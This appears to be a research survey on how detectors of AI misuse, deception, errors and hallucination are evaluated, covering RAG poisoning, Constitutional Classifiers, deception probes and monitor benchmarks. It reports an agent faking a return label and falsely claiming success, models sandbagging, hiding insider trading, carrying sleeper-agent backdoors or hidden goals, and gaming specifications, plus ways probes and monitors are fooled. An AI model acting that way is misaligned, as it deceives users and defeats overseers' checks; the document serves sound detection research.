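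They also trained their own detector and tested it on the medical collection. With both clues present, its AUC was 1.000. After they used shuffled words as filler to bring the poisoned documents to the usual length, the AUC was still 0.953, but the TPR at the detector's own threshold had fallen from 100% to 1.4%. Resetting the threshold to an FPR of 5% would have raised the TPR to 68%. With both clues gone, the AUC was 0.503, so no threshold could help. Similar changes gave AUCs of 0.518 in the general collection and 0.511 in the financial one.

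The values near 0.50 apply to this one detector, not to all ten filters. A decision-tree model with the same inputs kept an AUC of 1.000 after the lengths were matched, but fell to 0.571 when both clues were removed. In the medical test with both clues removed, only 18% of the poisoned documents still came up in the search for their question, so the result covers only a small share of the original positives.

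Kumar and Sahaym found the same clues in other published tests. Of the 21 evaluations they examined, at least 8 used poisoned documents that contained the question, and in another 5, length or repetition hinted at which documents were poisoned. In one of those 5, every benign document had 100 words and the poisoned ones had 119 to 162, so word count alone gave an AUC of 0.999.

Kumar and Sahaym propose that researchers report, for each test set, the share of poisoned documents that contain the question and the share whose length falls between the 5th and 95th percentiles of benign lengths. In their four collections, these figures showed where detection would be nearly perfect. But they were poor at predicting results for a particular filter and attack, getting the direction wrong in 40 of 90 cases.

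### Cases that the detector refuses to judge

When the detector is a chatbot, its refusals can also change which test cases are counted. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested language models as screeners of biological sequences, using 100 stand-ins for toxins and 100 harmless sequences. Claude Opus 4.8 refused to assess 71 of the toxin stand-ins and 18 of the harmless sequences. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 57 and 37, respectively. The TPRs and FPRs reported for these models therefore cover only about half of the sequences, and the missing half contains more toxin stand-ins than harmless ones.

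Suppose Opus 4.8 flagged 27 of the 29 toxin stand-ins it assessed, for a TPR of 93% on assessed cases. If a refusal lets the sequence through, the TPR over all 100 stand-ins is 27%. If a refusal blocks the sequence, the TPR is 98%, but the FPR is at least 18%. The relevant figure depends on how the surrounding system handles refusals, so leaving them out omits the most important part of the result.

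### What developers find in their own traffic

A detector's false positive rate (FPR) can depend heavily on which benign questions are used to test it. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers read conversations with its Claude models and block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the paper on the first version, reports an FPR of 1.50% on chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions. On graduate-level chemistry questions from GPQA, the FPR was 26.05%, about 17 times as high.

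Both sets consist of harmless chemistry questions, so the subject alone doesn't determine how hard a negative is. According to the paper, the difference comes from the classifiers' limited understanding of technical content. Larger classifiers generally had lower FPRs on these questions at the same level of protection. Some hard negatives may therefore become easy as detectors improve, and a test set that now separates good detectors may stop doing so.

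*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first system refused 0.38% of requests on production traffic. The newer system flagged 0.05% of exchanges on live traffic. In experiments with earlier versions, the researchers chose thresholds at which the classifiers flagged 0.1% of WildChat. The jailbreak results suggest that real chats like these are a better basis for choosing thresholds than curated instructions.

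A flag rate on unlabelled traffic is not quite an FPR, because some of the flagged exchanges may really be harmful:

$$\text{flag rate} = \pi\,\text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}$$

where π is the base rate. If harmful exchanges are rare, the FPR can be at most slightly above the flag rate, so 0.05% still puts a useful limit on false alarms. It reveals nothing about missed attacks, which Cunningham and colleagues looked for separately by paying people to try to break the system.

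A low flag rate can also hide a high FPR for a small group of users. If one exchange in a thousand were a question like those in GPQA, and a classifier wrongly flagged 26% of them, these errors would add only 0.026 percentage points to the overall flag rate, so chemists would notice the problem long before it was visible in the company's average.

Google DeepMind reports its benign sets separately. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They consider these requests especially difficult to detect because they closely resemble common and valuable requests from defenders of computer systems, and somewhat resemble ordinary coding requests, which are even more common.

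Kramár and colleagues use four kinds of negatives in their tests: short prompts unrelated to cyberattacks, short hard negatives, hard negatives in longer conversations, and random traffic with very long prompts. They call false alarms on the unrelated prompts "overtriggering". One existing type of probe raised too many false alarms on long prompts, which a test with only short benign prompts would not have shown.

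Kramár and colleagues choose each threshold by minimising a weighted sum of error rates on a validation set, with the most weight on overtriggering. Of the four kinds of negatives, only the short unrelated prompts are in that validation set. They left out the others to avoid tuning the threshold to the kinds of prompts they later tested on. False alarms on defensive security questions therefore don't affect the threshold. This makes sense for a general chatbot, where such questions are a small part of the traffic, but a security firm using the same threshold could get far more false alarms than the validation results suggest.

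## Which cases test a detector of deception or misbehaviour?

*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes two runs of the same task from its collection of simulated everyday tasks. A user asked an AI agent to return a cabinet bought on Amazon and to forward the email with the return label to a friend. Forwarding failed because the label attachment was unreadable. In one run, the agent told the user so. In the other, it created a text file with the original filename, emailed it and reported that it had sent the printable label. The dishonest run got the higher score for completing the task.

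A reader can't tell from the wording that the report is false, because the same sentence would have been true if forwarding had worked. A reply alone is usually enough to tell whether it explains how to make a toxic gas, but whether it is deceptive depends on what the model had seen, believed and perhaps intended.

### Opportunity and reason

A case can test for deception only if the model had both an opportunity and a reason to deceive. A request for a roast chicken recipe seldom provides either. Zhang and colleagues create a reason by adding pressure to a task, such as a notice from an apparent authority, a threat to the agent's future use or a limit on how often it can query a service. They built 477 pressured variants of 257 tasks, each paired with a version of the same task without the pressure.

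An agent may finish a task before the test puts pressure on it. Zhang and colleagues delayed the notice that applied the pressure until the fifteenth turn in each of 24 tasks, and Gemini 3.8 Flash received it in only 9. Six of its runs were still deceptive, including four in which the notice never appeared.

Including every run of a pressured task would therefore bring in runs without any pressure, but including only the runs in which the notice arrived would leave out four of the six deceptive ones. It may be better to select runs in which the agent had an opportunity to deceive. A test could include every run in which a tool failed or an instruction conflicted with the user's before the agent's last report. Anyone can check this in the log without knowing whether the report was honest.

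### What did the model know?

In *AgentDecept*, a language model compares each report with the log. A tool call's result counts as known to the agent only from the next turn, because the agent writes its whole message before the call runs. Negatives include honestly reported failures and false reports based on corrupted tool results that the agent had no reason to distrust.

To label a report as concealment or evasion, the judge needs evidence that the agent knew the missing fact. To label it as falsification, the judge needs only an explicit claim that the log contradicts. An agent that announces success without checking may therefore count as a positive. This rule suits a user who wants to know whether to trust a report, but not a researcher looking for deliberate deceit.

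Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers still lack examples of deliberate deception that they can label with confidence. A model may say something false by reflex, for example because it was trained to give wrong answers to any user named Alice. It may also be role-playing. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was cast as a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the President, it described its character's posture and steady voice between lines of dialogue, as a novelist would. A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Gemini was told that it was Qwen, another company's model, it maintained this under most questioning, and Smith and colleagues think its belief had changed and it was not lying.

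Doubtful labels can cause a worse detector to rank above a better one. Suppose a test has 100 replies to role-play prompts, all labelled deceptive, but 20 of them are not deceptive. The negatives are honest replies to ordinary prompts. A perfect detector of deception can't separate those 20 replies from the negatives, so its AUC is 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.90. A detector that only recognises role-play prompts separates all 100 replies from the negatives, so its AUC is 1.

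One response is to look for something narrower than deception. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, try to detect knowing falsehoods, statements that the model believes to be false. They accept three kinds of evidence for a belief: the conversation clearly establishes the fact, the model states it once the pressure to deny it is gone, or the model's training must have instilled it. Targeting knowing falsehoods avoids the question of intent, but Smith and colleagues had considered it and found that role-play and changed beliefs cause problems for this approach too.

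### Three choices of negatives

If the positives are false reports like the one about the label, the negatives can be unrelated chats, honest reports in the same scenario, or truthful turns from the same run.

| Negatives | Other differences from the positives | What a high AUC shows |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated ordinary chat | Subject, prompt, tools, pressure, length | The detector separates these lies from everyday use |
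| Honest replies in the same scenario | Wording, and sometimes the prompt | The detector responds to more than the scenario |
| Truthful turns in the same run | Position in the run, and the agent's activity at that point | The detector can tell where in a run the lie occurs |

A detector that responds to failed tools would separate lies about a tool failure from ordinary chat, but not from honest reports of the same failure. Using truthful turns from the same run as negative cases keeps the model, task and instructions the same. However, lies about a task tend to come near the end of a run, so a detector that gives later turns higher scores could get a high AUC without recognising lies.

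Some tests mix these kinds. Hollinsworth and colleagues gave agents an ordinary task and, in some runs, a secret instruction to do something else as well. The positives are all steps from when the agent starts on the secret task. The negatives are the earlier steps of those runs and all steps of runs without a secret instruction.

Suppose a detector responds only to the presence of the secret instruction, and a fifth of the negatives are earlier steps from runs with that instruction. It gives that fifth the same score as the positives and gives the rest lower scores, so its AUC is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.90. Separate AUCs for the two kinds of negatives would be 0.5 and 1, showing that the detector can't distinguish the positives from earlier steps in those runs.

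### Apollo Research's probes

*Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, reported an early success on an easy comparison. They tested linear probes, which compute a score as a weighted sum of a model's internal activations. The models were "sleeper agents" that Anthropic had trained to misbehave when a trigger appeared in the prompt. The probes predicted misbehaviour with AUCs above 0.99. But the positives and negatives also differed in whether the prompt contained the trigger, so the AUCs can't show whether a probe would recognise deception without a trigger. Smith and colleagues question whether such a model deceives strategically or only carries out a conditioned response.

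Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, used more varied scenarios in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). They trained one probe on contrasting instructions to be honest or dishonest, and another on replies to simple role-play scenarios. They then tested whether the probes could detect Llama 3.3 70B concealing insider trading, deliberately underperforming on a safety evaluation, or deceiving someone in a role-play.

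Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe separated deceptive from honest replies with AUCs between 0.96 and 0.999. They set its threshold on different cases, so that it flagged 1% of ordinary chats unrelated to deception. At this threshold it caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive replies.

The 1% false positive rate doesn't apply to honest replies in the same scenarios as the deceptive ones. Suppose the scores of honest and deceptive replies form two bell curves of equal width. A probe with an AUC of 0.96 that catches 95% of the deceptive replies would then flag about 20% of the honest ones. A probe with an AUC of 0.999 that catches 99% would flag about 2%. A bank that runs a trading agent would therefore need to know how often the probe flags honest trading reports.

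The AUCs also leave out replies that were too ambiguous to count as honest or deceptive. A model might well use ambiguous replies to mislead without stating a falsehood, so some of the omitted replies could be the most important ones to test.

Bilal Chughtai, who worked on the Apollo probes, also co-wrote the 2025 critique with Smith and Nanda. They point out that in the insider-trading scenario the model plays a trading bot called Alpha, which has an elaborate persona, and may take the prompt as an instruction to play a deceiver. The Apollo team called probes promising but not yet good enough for a robust defence.

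### AgentDecept's high AUC and low detection rate

Zhang and colleagues trained probes on falsification, concealment and evasion, and tested them on runs by Gemini models. The falsification probe had an AUC of 0.979 on 37 positive and 295 negative runs. A combined detector, which flags a run if any of the three probes does, had an AUC of 0.943.

| Share of neutral turns flagged | Falsifications caught | Deceptive runs of any kind caught |
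|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9% (7 of 37) | 17.9% (7 of 39) |
| 2% | 56.8% (21 of 37) | 35.9% (14 of 39) |
| 5% | 100% (37 of 37) | 74.4% (29 of 39) |

Thirty of the 37 falsifications score between the 1% and 5% thresholds, so a slightly different sample of neutral turns could change the detection rate greatly. The positives are also subject to sampling error; with 21 of 37 caught, a 95% confidence interval for the TPR is about 41% to 71%. The combined test has only two more positives than the falsification test, too few to say much about concealment or evasion.

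The TPR counts runs and the FPR counts turns, so it is hard to work out from the table how many alarms the probe would raise. Runs in *AgentDecept* averaged 16 turns. If the probe flagged 2% of neutral turns independently of each other, it would flag 28% of runs of that length. The AUC of 0.979 rules out a rate that high if it compares whole runs, as the counts of 37 and 295 suggest. At the 2% threshold, 16 positive runs go unflagged and score below every flagged negative run, so the AUC would be below 0.979 if more than about 5% of the negative runs were flagged. If the AUC does compare whole runs, then either the false alarms cluster in a few runs or the neutral turns are harder to classify than typical turns in the negative runs.

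Zhang and colleagues replayed each transcript through GLM-4.7-Flash and probed that model's internal states, rather than those of Gemini, which wrote the report. The result shows that another model's internal states can reveal a conflict between a log and a report, but it can't show that the probe detected Gemini's own knowledge or intent.

Limiting the test to Gemini runs does prevent a detector from scoring well just by identifying the model. Across the nine models in *AgentDecept*, the share of runs judged deceptive ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 5 to 24.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Ranking the pooled runs only by which model produced them would give an AUC of 0.74.

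### Different kinds of lies

In *Liars' Bench* (2025), Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues collected lies that differ in the model's reason for lying and in what the lie is about. Detectors that worked on one kind often failed on another, especially when the transcript alone didn't reveal the lie.

In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) tested more probes on four of the Liars' Bench test sets. The table gives AUCs for two probes on Mistral Small 3.1. The first is a logistic probe trained on other collections of lies. The second was trained on half of the test set itself and tested on the other half. Both read activations about two thirds of the way through the model, but the second reads them after a follow-up question about whether the last reply was deceptive.

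| Test set | What counts as a lie | Trained on other lies | Trained on the same set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | Claiming a false identity, such as being human, when told to convince the user | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Gender secret | Denying knowledge of the user's gender, which the model learned in training | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harm-pressure choice | Choosing a wrong answer when the right one might help an attack | 0.31 | 0.82 |
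| Harm-pressure knowledge report | Denying knowledge of how to do something hazardous | 0.13 | 0.95 |

The logistic probe's average AUC of 0.46 is near chance because it combines a useful result on one set with a reversed result on another. On the reversed set, the AUC of 0.13 means that the honest reply scored higher than the lie in 87% of pairs. Moustafa and colleagues conclude that the model represents a denial of hazardous knowledge in the opposite way to a direct fabrication.

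A simpler possibility is that the probe responds to the difference between denying dangerous knowledge, which sounds like a well-behaved assistant, and admitting to it, which sounds like misbehaviour. The AUC of 0.95 in the last column doesn't rule this out, because a probe trained on the same set could learn to distinguish "I don't know" from "I do".

The labels are also open to question. Smith and colleagues looked at an earlier version of the harm-pressure questions, in which the user asks for a single letter and says the right answer will help build a bioweapon. Gemma 3 often gave a wrong letter and then told the user that it was trying to disrupt their plan, which is hardly deception.

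Moustafa and colleagues trained probes on fabrications, exaggerations or omissions alone, and on all three kinds of lie together. No kind of training gave the best probe on all four test sets, and training on all three together did not give the best probe on any of them.

### Pairs of misbehaving and benign answers

*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests language models as monitors, which read another model's answer and judge whether that model misbehaved. It pairs each of 1,505 misbehaving answers, from insecure code to invented references, with a benign answer. If both answers in a pair respond to the same request, recognising risky requests doesn't help a monitor tell them apart. A monitor that looked only at the request would flag both or neither, so its miss rate (1 − TPR) and its FPR would add up to 1.

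To test for sycophancy, Yang and colleagues add a cue that points to a wrong answer, such as a line of metadata that names option A as correct. They keep a case only if the same model answers correctly without the cue and switches to the wrong answer with it. This makes it likely that the cue caused the error and excludes questions the model couldn't answer anyway. For specification gaming, in which a model exploits a loophole in the task, two experts must agree that the model exploited one.

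Other labels are less reliable. Some of the safety pairs come from a dataset in which people chose the better of two replies, and the better one may still be somewhat harmful. The filters also keep clear cases and drop doubtful ones, so real answers may be harder to judge than the test cases.

Across 22 monitors, those that missed less misbehaviour tended to raise more false alarms (the correlation between miss rate and FPR was −0.54). Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned a small model on insecure code, which cut its miss rate on such code from 0.59 to 0, with an FPR of 0.03. However, the model then missed 86% of specification gaming in coding tasks. Fine-tuning on sycophantic answers gave low miss rates almost everywhere, but FPRs of 0.64 to 0.93, the upper end of which is little better than flagging every answer.

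### Does the probe detect deception or only the scenario?

Ordinary chats are still a sensible first test. They are easy to collect, hardly anyone disputes their labels, and a probe that often flags them would be useless in a chatbot. Passing this test is necessary but not sufficient. Despite their criticism, Smith and colleagues call benchmarks such as *Liars' Bench* highly valuable and natural first steps. They argue that nobody can yet test whether existing probes work on strategic deception, not that the probes will fail.

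A harder test uses the same prompt for true and false answers. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, asked three language models to play 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. In the first version of the test, false answers came with a character's prompt and true answers with an ordinary assistant's prompt, so the prompt alone predicted the label perfectly. In the second, both came with the character's prompt. Many of the eight earlier probes they tested failed, particularly in the second version.

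von Klinski and colleagues looked for the cause with test sets that separate truth from things that usually accompany it. In one, the model must give the answer to a sum in square brackets. The true answer breaks this instruction, as in "(13)", while a false one obeys it, as in "[11]". A probe that responds to obedience would get these backwards. Each of the eight probes failed at least one of three such tests, though a new linear probe passed them all. These tests concern truth as the ordinary assistant would see it. A model that plays a flat-earther on request may not be deceiving anyone.

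Researchers can also cross the two things that might give the answer away. Most of the *FIBS* training data consists of existing conversations to which Hollinsworth and colleagues added a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a reply:

| | Reply is "Yes" | Reply is "No" |
|---|---|---|
| Original answer was honest | Honest | Lie |
| Original answer was deceptive | Lie | Honest |

If the four combinations are equally common, a detector that responds only to the original answer or only to the reply has an AUC of 0.5. Adding the two signals together doesn't help. If deceptive answers and "No" both raise the score, the honest "No" after a deceptive answer scores highest and the honest "Yes" after an honest answer scores lowest, with both lies in between. To do better than 0.5, the detector has to respond to how the reply relates to the answer. But the model under test didn't choose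 most of these replies, so they show how it processes a falsehood, not how it behaves when it decides to deceive.

Hollinsworth and colleagues come closer to such a decision with models trained to have hidden goals. One model falsely denies having a goal, and another truthfully denies having the same goal. The transcripts have the same structure and leave out the models' reasoning. A probe trained on *FIBS* separated the denials with an AUC of 0.995, flagging 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials. A reader couldn't identify the lies from the text, but the probe might be responding to some other difference between the models. In a test of whether probes can distinguish a model's true hidden goal from other goals, the AUC reached 0.997. Asking each model to deny both its own goal and the other's would cross model and goal in one test, as the table above crosses answer and reply.

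To test whether a probe detects deception in practice, researchers would need a scenario not used in its training, in which the model chooses its own replies and gives both honest and deceptive ones to the same prompt. They could then compute the AUC separately for each prompt. A probe that detects only the scenario would score 0.5.

That would still not distinguish strategic deception from habit. Smith and colleagues give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. If it keeps whining at an owner who clearly doesn't believe it, it has probably just learned that whining gets the door opened. The equivalent test for a model is to change what the listener believes, or what a lie would achieve, and see whether the model says something different.

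## Why are detectors of model errors hard to compare?

Many detectors are designed to predict when a model is wrong. An image classifier, for example, may come with an error score so that a person can check the answers most likely to be mistakes. When such a detector is tested, the positives are the model's errors and the negatives are its correct answers. Another model will make different errors on the same images, so its detector will be tested on different positives and negatives.

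### Each model sets its own test

Suppose models S and W answer the same ten questions, and a detector gives each question the same error score whichever model answers it. Question 1 has the highest score and question 10 the lowest.

| Model | Questions it gets wrong | Accuracy | AUC of the detector | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 3 and 6 | 80% | 0.625 | 0.33 |
| W | 1, 2, 3 and 6 | 60% | 0.917 | 0.92 |

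The detector's scores are identical for both models, but it looks far better on the weaker one. Questions 1 and 2 score above both of S's errors, so they are hard negatives in the test for S but easy positives in the test for W.

Average precision is also hard to compare because its floor is roughly the model's error rate. *Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (2019) warned that average precision can rise either because the detector has improved or because the model makes more errors.

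Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020) concluded in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* that AUCs for detecting errors can't be compared directly between models. They accepted such comparisons in many tests of out-of-domain detection, where the positives are inputs from outside the training domain, because the labels are the same for every model. Adversarial attacks may be an exception, since an attack generally alters the input differently for each model.

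The problem can also arise when every method starts from the same classifier. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* that many methods change the classifier they are meant to check, for example by changing what it is trained to optimise. A method that makes the classifier worse can get a higher AUC because it can add easily detected errors to its own test cases.

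Out-of-domain tests avoid this, but Jaeger and colleagues objected that they don't measure how well a detector finds the classifier's errors. If a classifier recognises an ape of an unfamiliar breed, there is no error to detect. If it mistakes an ordinary ape for a bear, an out-of-domain test still rewards the detector for giving that image a low score.

*Which models are innately best at uncertainty estimation?* (2022) defends using AUC to compare hundreds of models because it can "normalize" differences in accuracy. If the scores of errors and correct answers keep the same distributions, AUC doesn't depend on how many errors a model makes, but it still depends on which errors those are. S and W differ both in how many errors they make and in which ones.

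### Risk and coverage

People who rely on a model and its detector will mostly care how many wrong answers get through. Suppose the system answers only when the error score is below a threshold. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Jaeger and colleagues recommended an existing metric, the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which averages selective risk over all levels of coverage, so lower values are better.

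At 50% coverage, model S answers questions 6 to 10 and gets one wrong, so its selective risk is 0.2. The AURC, which is the average selective risk over all ten levels of coverage, is 0.118 for S and 0.149 for W, so S, the better model, now gets the better (lower) score.

Jaeger and colleagues found a real case of this reversal. ConfidNet learns to predict the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class. Monte Carlo dropout averages many runs of a network with random parts switched off. ConfidNet has a higher AUC than dropout on two standard image collections, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. But dropout also makes the classifier more accurate, and it had a lower AURC on both collections, by less than 2% on CIFAR-10 (0.00523 vs. 0.00532) and by 8% on CIFAR-100 (0.0670 vs. 0.0727).

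Rounding can change a detector's AUC. A simple error score is 1 minus the classifier's highest class probability. 32-bit arithmetic rounds many probabilities close to 1 to exactly 1, which creates ties between scores. For one very accurate classifier on CIFAR-10, switching to 64-bit numbers raised the AUC of this score from 0.859 to 0.949.

### How much should a confident mistake count?

Three of the four people who recommended AURC later co-wrote a critique of it, *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024). The paper showed that AURC gives too much weight to errors made with high confidence. At low coverage the system answers only a few cases, so one wrong answer makes the selective risk very high.

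With 20 answers, an error in the most confident one adds 0.180 to AURC, while an error in the eleventh adds only 0.033. A model can therefore be better in both accuracy and AUC and still have a worse AURC:

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers, counted from the most confident | 1st, 18th, 19th, 20th | 12th to 16th |
| Accuracy | 80% | 75% |
| AUC | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| AURC (lower is better) | 0.195 | 0.106 |
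| AUGRC (lower is better) | 0.060 | 0.081 |

The last row shows the replacement that Traub and colleagues propose, the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve. Generalized risk divides the number of wrong answers that get through by the number of all questions, including those the system declines to answer. If A is the detector's AUC and a is the model's accuracy, then

$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-A)\,a\,(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$$

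AUGRC is half the probability that, of two cases drawn at random, both are errors or one is an error that the detector scores below the correct answer. The paper's explanation leaves out the "half", but the formula requires it. Raising either A or a always lowers AUGRC. AUGRC is 0.08 for model S and 0.10 for model W.

On CIFAR-10, Traub and colleagues found that the images behind the most confident errors were ambiguous or had wrong labels. A few such images were enough to give a method with lower accuracy and a lower AUC the better AURC. This weakens the argument that AURC should weight confident errors heavily because they are the most dangerous. When Traub and colleagues ranked 13 methods by AUGRC instead of AURC, the top three changed on five of six data sets.

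Risk-coverage measures let us compare models on the same questions, but their values still depend on which questions we choose. If we add ten questions that S and W both answer correctly and that get the lowest error scores, AUGRC falls to a quarter of its original value for each model, 0.02 for S and 0.025 for W. This happens because the number of bad pairs stays the same but is now divided by four times as many pairs. The order of the models doesn't change, but the new values can't be compared with those from the original test.

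### Correct and false answers to the same question

A language model hallucinates when it gives a fluent answer that is false or unsupported. In tests of hallucination detectors, the positives are usually whole answers. If a test includes several answers to each question, a detector may get a high AUC by recognising which questions the model can't answer, as with the maths problems that Bulut studied.

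Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim (2026) measured this effect in *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-Rank Multilinear Decomposition*. They compared their own detector, LOTUS, with HARP and ACT-ViT. All three take a language model's internal states as input and are trained on answers labelled as correct or hallucinated. For each question, the researchers collected ten answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and ten from LLaMA-3.1-8B.

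A question counts as "known" if at least one of the ten answers is correct. The test contains a quarter of the known questions and all the unknown ones. All ten answers to an unknown question are wrong, so these questions supply only positives, and a detector can raise its pooled AUC just by recognising them. The known questions differ between the two models, so the test also differs.

Within-question AUROC compares each hallucinated answer only with correct answers to the same question. The table gives both AUCs, averaged over five random splits of the data.

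| Questions and model | HARP, pooled | HARP, within | ACT-ViT, pooled | ACT-ViT, within | LOTUS, pooled | LOTUS, within |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, Qwen | 0.775 | 0.678 | 0.854 | 0.785 | 0.878 | 0.821 |
| TruthfulQA, LLaMA | 0.796 | 0.678 | 0.891 | 0.835 | 0.892 | 0.827 |
| TyDiQA-GP, Qwen | 0.799 | 0.827 | 0.828 | 0.819 | 0.879 | 0.881 |
| TyDiQA-GP, LLaMA | 0.750 | 0.759 | 0.794 | 0.805 | 0.825 | 0.813 |

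On TruthfulQA, all three detectors have lower AUCs within questions, and HARP's falls the most, by about 0.10 and 0.12. On TyDiQA-GP the two AUCs are close, possibly because each question comes with a passage containing the answer, so there may be fewer questions the model is bound to get wrong. The within-question figures are less precise because they use only questions with both correct and hallucinated answers. HARP's 0.678 on LLaMA has a standard deviation of 0.08 across the five splits.

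Some detectors give the same score to all ten answers to a question. Semantic entropy, for example, groups the answers by meaning and measures how much they vary. Every pair of answers within a question then ties, so the within-question AUROC is always 0.5. Sharma and colleagues left these detectors out of their within-question comparison.

These detectors can still help someone who asks a chatbot a single question decide whether to trust the answer. Within-question AUROC matters more if a system must pick the best of several answers to the same question.

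Detectors are also hard to compare when researchers split the data differently. HARP's published code splits individual answers between the training and test sets, so the same question can appear in both, and the detector can learn how often the model gets that question wrong. Sharma and colleagues kept all answers to a question in the same set for every detector.

### Labels that favour short answers

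To label thousands of answers cheaply, researchers often compare them with a reference answer using ROUGE-L, which scores the overlap in words that appear in both texts in the same order. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) examined the common rule of labeling an answer a hallucination if it scores below 0.3. If the reference is one word and an answer of n words contains it, the score is 2/(n + 1). The answer "Mercury" scores 1, but "The metal you want is mercury" scores 2/7, or about 0.29, so the rule labels it a hallucination. The rule would mislabel any correct answer of six or more words when the reference is one word.

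A detector can therefore predict some of these labels from length alone. *The Illusion of Progress* reports that simple measures, such as the mean and standard deviation of answer length, often match or beat more complex detectors, including semantic entropy. Length may also be related to actual errors, since a model might write more when it can't answer correctly. In either case, a detector that examines a model's internal states should have to beat the AUC of a simple word count.

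The study also relabelled the answers with a language model as judge. This changed the AUCs of six detectors on Mistral's answers to NQ-Open, a set of real search queries:

| Detector | AUC with ROUGE labels | AUC with the judge's labels |
|---|---|---|
| eRank | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| EigenScore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |
| LN-Entropy | 0.718 | 0.645 |
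| LogDet | 0.628 | 0.508 |

With the new labels, semantic entropy moves from fourth place to first, although the answers and the detectors' scores are the same. (The paper reports a 45.9% drop in perplexity's AUC, but that is relative to the lower value; relative to the original 0.852, the drop is 31%.) New labels don't always lower AUC. For Llama's answers to trivia questions, perplexity's AUC rose from 0.733 to 0.789.

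Human raters checked 200 of the answers and agreed more with the judge than with ROUGE. They found that 40% of the answers ROUGE labelled as hallucinations were wrong, compared with 74% of those the judge labelled. The sample was chosen to include many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so ROUGE probably does better on ordinary answers.

Papers also differ in how they treat refusals. *The Illusion of Progress* counts them as hallucinations, while *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark with 17 data sets and 16 detectors, leaves them out of both classes. Suppose model W declines to answer questions 1 and 2 instead of getting them wrong. The detector's AUC is still 0.917 if refusals count as hallucinations, but 0.833 if they are left out. Leaving refusals out can therefore make a detector look worse when the model declines the questions on which its errors would be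 easiest to detect.

### Benchmarks that contain the answer

*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested 22 detection methods on six collections of answers, using up to 12 language models. In four of the collections, the prompt contains both a correct answer and a hallucinated one, so a detector could get a high AUC from differences in wording unrelated to the model's knowledge.

TxtEmb is a baseline that measures how similar the words of a hallucinated answer are to those of the reference answer, without using the language model. Its AUC was 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on legal questions, 0.71 on medical ones and 0.69 on TruthfulQA. It was about 0.50 on the other two collections, HaluBench and RAGTruth, where a model writes its answer freely and someone labels it later.

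Hussain and Kantarcioglu flag any method whose AUC is within 0.05 of TxtEmb's on the same collection. They accept an AUC above 0.85 as validated only if it exceeds TxtEmb's by more than 0.05 and the lower end of its 95% confidence interval is above 0.80. They also check AUCs above 0.85 by shuffling the labels 30 times and recomputing the AUC, which should then be near 0.5.

Two detectors can have the same AUC but make different mistakes, so a method with an AUC similar to TxtEmb's may still be detecting hallucination. The paper's conclusion that it isn't is too strong. TxtEmb also uses the reference answer, which a detector in use wouldn't have. The flag shows that a high AUC on that collection is weak evidence that a method works, but it doesn't show that the method fails.

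The two collections without answers in the prompt provide better evidence. On HaluBench, two classifiers trained on the model's internal states reached AUCs of about 0.91, while every method that used no labels was near chance. On RAGTruth, all 22 methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57. Its test split has only about 100 answers, so a useless detector could easily score anywhere from 0.38 to 0.62. We would expect these scores if none of the methods works there, though a weak one could have gone unnoticed.

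### Which tokens can be false?

Some detectors score each token (a word or part of a word) instead of the whole answer, so that a chatbot can highlight the doubtful parts. Most tokens are words such as "the" or "was", which can't be made-up facts on their own. They are easy negatives for any detector that gives higher scores to names, dates and numbers.

Suppose an answer has 100 tokens, of which ten belong to names, dates or numbers and 90 are ordinary words. Three of the ten are false, so the test has 3 positives and 97 negatives. Both detectors in the table score the ordinary words below the other ten tokens.

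| Detector | AUC over all tokens | AUC over names, dates and numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Partly separates false facts from true ones | 0.978 | 0.70 |
| Gives every name, date and number the same score | 0.964 | 0.50 |

The second detector can't distinguish true dates from false ones, but its AUC over all tokens is only 0.014 lower than the first detector's. On entity tokens alone (names, dates and numbers), the gap is 0.20.

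The main drawback of testing only entity tokens is that this omits hallucinations that contain no entity, such as a false statement that a drug "raises" blood pressure or an answer that leaves out the word "not". Long names can also dominate the token count, as large defects do when researchers count pixels.

Token scores can also end up measuring answer length. Suppose a detector flags an answer if any token exceeds a threshold, and each harmless token independently has a 1% chance of doing so. The detector would flag 10% of correct answers with 10 tokens and 47% of those with 64. If the labels are also biased against long answers, this fault could raise the AUC.

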